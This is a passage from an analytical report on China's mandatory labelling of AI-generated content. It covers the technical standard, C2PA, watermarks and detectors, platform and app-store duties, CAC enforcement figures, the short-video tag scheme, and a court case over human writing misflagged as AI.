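TC260's security guide of 28 August 2025 describes stronger protection. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025) lists digital signatures and two ways of binding a label to its content. Without binding, a forger could copy a validly signed label from one picture into another. A cryptographic hash of the picture prevents this, but the hash no longer matches once a platform compresses the image, because compression changes the data. The other method, a content fingerprint, summarises the picture's features and is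 meant to survive such small changes. Under the guide, all of this goes in a JSON structure called "SecurityData", which can hold both data that anyone can verify and data that only selected parties can.

If a provider signs all seven entries in its label, the signature becomes invalid when the first platform enters its own code. The signature should cover the content and the provider's own entries, but not the entries that platforms must change.

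### Comparison with Content Credentials

The main alternative outside China is the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its labels, called Content Credentials, are also metadata, but they have a digital signature built in. A credential from Adobe's image generator records the issuer, the date, the AI tool and the general editing actions, according to Adobe's *Content Credentials 概觀* ("Content Credentials overview"). C2PA can also keep earlier credentials when someone edits a file, preserving the kind of history that the Chinese label overwrites.

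C2PA is voluntary, however, while Article 6 obliges every platform it covers to check for a label. A C2PA signature is useless if the platform doesn't check for it. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the news media standards body IPTC, reports tests that the publication Indicator ran in March 2026. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. But some images from Meta AI got no label on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube, although Meta marks its images in their XMP data and Instagram recognised them. Screenshots remove Content Credentials just as they remove the AIGC field.

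A company that serves both markets may want an AIGC label and a C2PA credential in the same file. The one-copy rule in clause 6 probably doesn't prevent this, since it seems aimed at duplicates of the AIGC field. The larger problem is that a C2PA signature normally covers the rest of the file, including its other metadata. When a Chinese platform enters its code in the AIGC field, the file no longer matches its credential unless the platform issues a new one.

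### Watermarks and detection as a backstop

The drafters knew that metadata was fragile. Yu writes that digital watermarks are more robust but require technical skills that many small and medium-sized platforms lack. The drafters therefore required metadata and left stronger protection up to each company.

A watermark can survive where metadata can't because it is part of the picture or sound. A screenshot of a watermarked image, for example, still contains the marked pixels. Under TC260's 2023 guide, as Inside Privacy reported, any five seconds of a generated video or ten seconds of generated audio had to contain the full watermark, so that a short clip would still be identifiable. Providers were also supposed to have a tool for extracting the watermark. GB 45438-2025 contains none of these specifications. Without a shared format, a platform can read another company's watermark only if that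 company provides a way to read it.

Strong JPEG compression can also damage watermarks, and attackers can remove them by having another AI model regenerate a picture so that it looks the same, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. Detection software, which needs no label, is even less reliable on unfamiliar material. The same analysis cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had edited part of a real one. Detectors trained on the output of one model lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models.

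TC260's detection guide is meant to help platforms with the third step of Article 6. The draft covered the design, development and testing of detection tools for text, images, audio and video, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls TC260's guidance on detection vague and notes that no binding rule sets a measurable accuracy level. A platform with a poor detector can therefore fully comply with Article 6 and still miss most of the AI content that reaches it without metadata.

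In a February 2026 article, Yu promises further work on watermarks, detection and the mutual recognition of hidden labels between platforms, along with new guides for AI agents and digital humans. Mutual recognition would address part of Shen's complaint about differences between platforms, but it would not help with screenshots, which have no metadata label.

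## How platforms applied the rules and how regulators enforced them

Platforms and AI developers announced their labelling tools in late August 2025, a few days before the rules took effect. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists the main changes in an AI-generated digest that is marked as such.

Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, told creators to declare any use of AI. If a creator doesn't, Douyin runs detection software and puts a cautionary tag on material it suspects is AI-generated. It also adds hidden labels to make videos easier to trace. Douyin's rules had already required AI labels since 2023, along with real-name registration for virtual humans. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known abroad as RedNote, published a three-step guide to tagging AI posts and reserved the right to add the tag itself.

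Among the AI developers, Zhipu put an "AI-generated" notice in its Qingyan chatbot and now adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, which is a cautious reading of the rule on copying. SenseTime put "AI-generated" tags on its digital humans and disclaimers in its chatbot's conversations. It also gave business partners an API and documentation for building labels into their own products. These make it easier for app developers to add labels but don't settle which company is liable if one is missing.

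### What users and app stores have to do

Article 10 of the Measures requires users to declare AI-generated content, with no exception for files the generator has already labelled. Someone who downloads a correctly labelled picture from a chatbot and posts it on Xiaohongshu therefore still has to declare it as AI-generated.

The rest of Article 10 applies to everyone, including people who never post anything. It forbids maliciously tampering with labels, supplying tools for doing so, and using improper labels to harm other people's lawful rights. The last of these would cover a person who adds a false AI label to a rival's genuine photograph. A website that advertises removing AI labels is an obvious target of the ban on tools. A general-purpose program for cleaning metadata is a harder case, because people also use such programs to delete their location from photographs.

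Platforms do most of the policing of users. They can limit a post's reach, remove it or restrict the account, according to Shangyou News's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), a reprint of a report by the state broadcaster CCTV.

App stores have a narrower duty under Article 7, which requires them to ask developers about generative AI when they review an app for listing, and to check the labelling materials of those who offer it. Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its store, according to a CAC notice of 6 July 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were also rechecking apps already in their stores. Rechecks are useful because a provider can change a chatbot's interface from its own servers, so a label can disappear after review without a new version passing through the store.

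### Enforcement from November 2025 to April 2026

The first enforcement action targeted apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* dates it to 25 November 2025, less than three months after the rules took effect. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that regulators summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps and set deadlines for corrections, and that some apps were removed from app stores or shut down.

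The CAC next acted against users who post content. On 12 February 2026, it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. The date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) names Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat among the platforms concerned. Li writes that the accounts were removed, but TechNode writes only that they were penalised, which could also mean a temporary ban.

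The violations TechNode describes are fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents, all of which would get an account into trouble in China even with a label. The figures therefore aren't evidence of how the CAC treats someone who posts a harmless AI-generated landscape and forgets to declare it.

The CAC also ordered platforms to step up their inspections. A platform that never looked for undeclared AI content would find it hard to show that it had followed this order, even if the CAC's Yu Yonghe is right that Article 6 does not require platforms to look for it.

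On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance services: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. TechNode calls two of them CapCut and Dreamina, the names of their international counterparts, but the action concerned the Chinese services. The action matters more to AI companies than the February figures because the regulator named the providers of AI generation services, not just the accounts that used them.

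The CAC found that the three platforms had not effectively implemented the labelling requirements. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 generative AI measures and the labelling Measures. The consequences included regulatory interviews, correction orders and warnings. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the authorities also penalised the individuals responsible.

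Reuters noted that the statement gave no details of these penalties. Other companies can't tell from it whether ByteDance left out the visible label, made it too small or failed to write the metadata. But the reference to the Cybersecurity Law suggests that the CAC treats a labelling failure as a breach of one of that law's more general duties.

The AI-written summary in OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a figure of over 98,000 accounts removed by the authorities. This is far above the February figure and is not reliable without the official notice behind it.

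### The short-video tags

On 21 March 2026 the CAC announced a second labelling scheme, which is easy to confuse with the standard but covers short videos of every kind, including those made without AI. It said platforms' inconsistent labels had let staged stories, disguised marketing and AI content pass as real. By then, six platforms (Douyin, Kuaishou, Tencent, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Weibo) had put new labels on about 600,000 existing videos and removed more than 37,000, according to Yang (2026), in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*.

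The policy followed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling*. It extended a trial at 12 platforms to the whole country. MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026) lists the shopping site Taobao among the 12, so the scheme is not limited to video apps.

Every platform must now offer six tags, and an uploader has to choose one before the video can go online. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) gives them as:

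- fictional or dramatised content;
- AI-generated content;
- marketing information;
- reposted content;
- personal opinions;
- no label required, for videos that document real events.

Viewers don't see the last tag. According to China Daily's summary of the policy, platforms must also check the tags on new videos and review old videos in batches, adding or correcting tags where necessary.

An AI-generated advertisement or drama fits two of these tags. If the platform accepts only one, the AI tag is the safer choice, because Article 10 of the Measures requires a declaration of AI content whatever else the video is. Viewers then won't know from the tag that the video is an advertisement or fiction, so the creator would have to say so in the caption.

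An uploader who selects the platform's "AI-generated content" tag has in effect made the user's declaration, but the tag doesn't replace the label that the standard requires. The generation provider puts that label into the picture, where it stays if somebody downloads the video, while the tag appears on the platform's page. A provider whose video generator leaves out the opening label has still broken the standard, even if the uploader adds the tag.

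State media have mixed up the two schemes. Zhang Xiaowen (2026) writes in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, that platforms began applying the tags in full on 14 June. Zhang adds that an AI notice must appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the picture's width. These figures don't appear in China Daily's or Xinhua's account of the May policy. They also don't match the standard, which requires a label in the opening picture for at least two seconds, with text 5% as high as the picture's shortest side.

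A company that follows Zhang's version instead of the standard may not comply. A notice that first appears after two and a half seconds would meet Zhang's version but not the standard. In a vertical video 1080 pixels wide, both rules give 54 pixels, but the standard applies this to the height of the letters. If a designer took Zhang's 5% as the width of the whole notice, the letters of AI生成 ("AI-generated") would be only about 18 pixels high. In a horizontal 1920 by 1080 video, Zhang's 5% of the width is 96 pixels, compared with the standard's 54.

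The CAC reported the first results in a notice of 10 July 2026. In nearly two months, the main platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos that broke the tagging rules, acted against more than 21,000 accounts and corrected or added tags more than 1.275 million times. Corrections outnumbered removals by about five to one, so platforms usually added a missing tag rather than removing the video. The CAC also had local regulators summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not enforced the tags strictly.

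The accounts named in the notice had staged their videos with people. The videos showed delivery riders collapsing at the roadside with a child in tow, quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and a Bentley owner rescuing newlyweds stranded on a motorway. The notice doesn't mention AI in any of these cases.

### AI micro-dramas

Since 1 September 2026, a separate rule has applied to micro-dramas, which people mostly watch on their phones. The National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, issued the rule, which covers dramas with episodes of less than twenty minutes, according to Beijing News's *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026). Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026) reports that a drama generated or produced with AI must have a notice in a conspicuous place in every episode.

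The new rule prevents producers from arguing, as they could under the standard alone, that a serial released as one long file needs a label only in its opening picture. It also requires the drama itself to carry the label, so a studio can't rely on its video generator's label, which may not survive editing. The simplest way to comply is to add a label of the size the standard requires to the opening picture of each episode after the final edit.

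### What the enforcement figures measure

The CAC's totals for 2026 look like a series, but they count different things.

| Announced | What the total covers | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Unlabelled AI content, including fabrication and impersonation | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| 12 May | Staged and other illegal short videos since January | Over 520,000 | Over 68,000 |
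| 6 July | AI misuse, first phase of a campaign | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 10 July | Short videos that broke the tagging rules | Over 241,000 | Over 21,000 |
| 2 September | AI misuse, second phase of the same campaign | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

The two largest figures come from a campaign that began in April 2026. Its first phase targeted poor labelling, unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of training data. Regulators in Jiangsu province opened a channel for the public to report missing labels and other violations. The CAC's notice doesn't break down the six million items, so the share that concerned labels is unknown.

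The second phase had even less to do with labelling. Its notice, which National Business Daily reprinted, describes seven kinds of case, none of which is about a missing label. They include vulgar remakes of classic novels, face-swapped celebrities, violent videos and AI-run accounts that post fake comments. The notice credits the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot with stricter labelling but gives no numbers. Xinhua's English report presents the 5.61 million items as the result of the campaign, but that total is smaller than the one announced in July, so it must cover only the second phase.

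Even the February total, the one most closely tied to labelling, can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because nobody has published the number of AI items that should have had a label. According to Xinhua's April report, people in China produced more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. The items removed in February would equal less than 0.03% of that. Such a small share could mean that nearly everything was labelled, but it could equally mean that regulators found only a tiny part of the unlabelled content. The comparison is also loose, since many clips never reach a public platform and the removals may include text and pictures.

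An auditor measuring compliance has to start with files whose origin is known, as Indicator did in its March 2026 tests of Western platforms. A Chinese version would need each AI-generated file as an original, a screenshot declared as AI-generated and an undeclared screenshot, since Article 6 treats the three differently. It would also need genuine photographs and human writing, to measure how often platforms wrongly label them as AI-generated. The CAC's notices don't include that error rate or the share of AI-generated files that platforms label correctly.

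### Human work flagged as AI

Mistakes of this second kind have reached the courts. The Beijing Internet Court's *平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026) summarises the case of Tang, a user who posted a short written answer on a platform that required creators to label AI content. The platform decided that the answer contained unlabelled AI material, hid it and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract.

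The platform argued that software had identified the text as AI-generated and a human reviewer had confirmed it. It refused to explain how, saying this would reveal technical secrets. The court accepted that the contract allowed the platform to check for AI content, but required a reasonable basis for the result. It reasoned that Tang could not be expected to produce drafts of an answer written on the spot, while the platform controlled the software and its output. Because the platform had not explained its finding, the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

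The court put the burden of explanation on the platform and did not have to decide whether Tang wrote the text. This matters to anyone accused in this way, because it is almost impossible to prove that one wrote a short comment without help. The platform had also gone further than the notice that Article 6 provides for suspected content, hiding the text and imposing a ban under its own rules.

Universities have had the same problem with essays. Liu Xiaoming, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, told China National Radio in November 2026 that current text detectors are about 80% to 90% accurate. One student's original thesis proposal scored 22.4% for suspected AI content, while a text the student had just generated with AI scored 0%. The platforms' own systems may be more or less accurate than these academic detectors.

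A detector with 90% accuracy would still produce many false accusations on a platform where most people write their own posts. Suppose users post a million human texts and 100,000 undeclared AI texts, and the detector is right about 90% of each. It flags 90,000 of the AI texts but also 100,000 of the human ones, so more than half of the flagged posts were written by people. With that many errors, a "suspected" notice is tolerable, but a ban is much harder to justify.

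Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, advised platforms to give users the reasons for a decision, offer a convenient way to appeal and match the sanction to the seriousness of the violation, according to Shangyou News. This is only advice, but a platform that buys its detection from another company should ask for an explanation of each result as well as a percentage, because it may have to justify the result to a judge.
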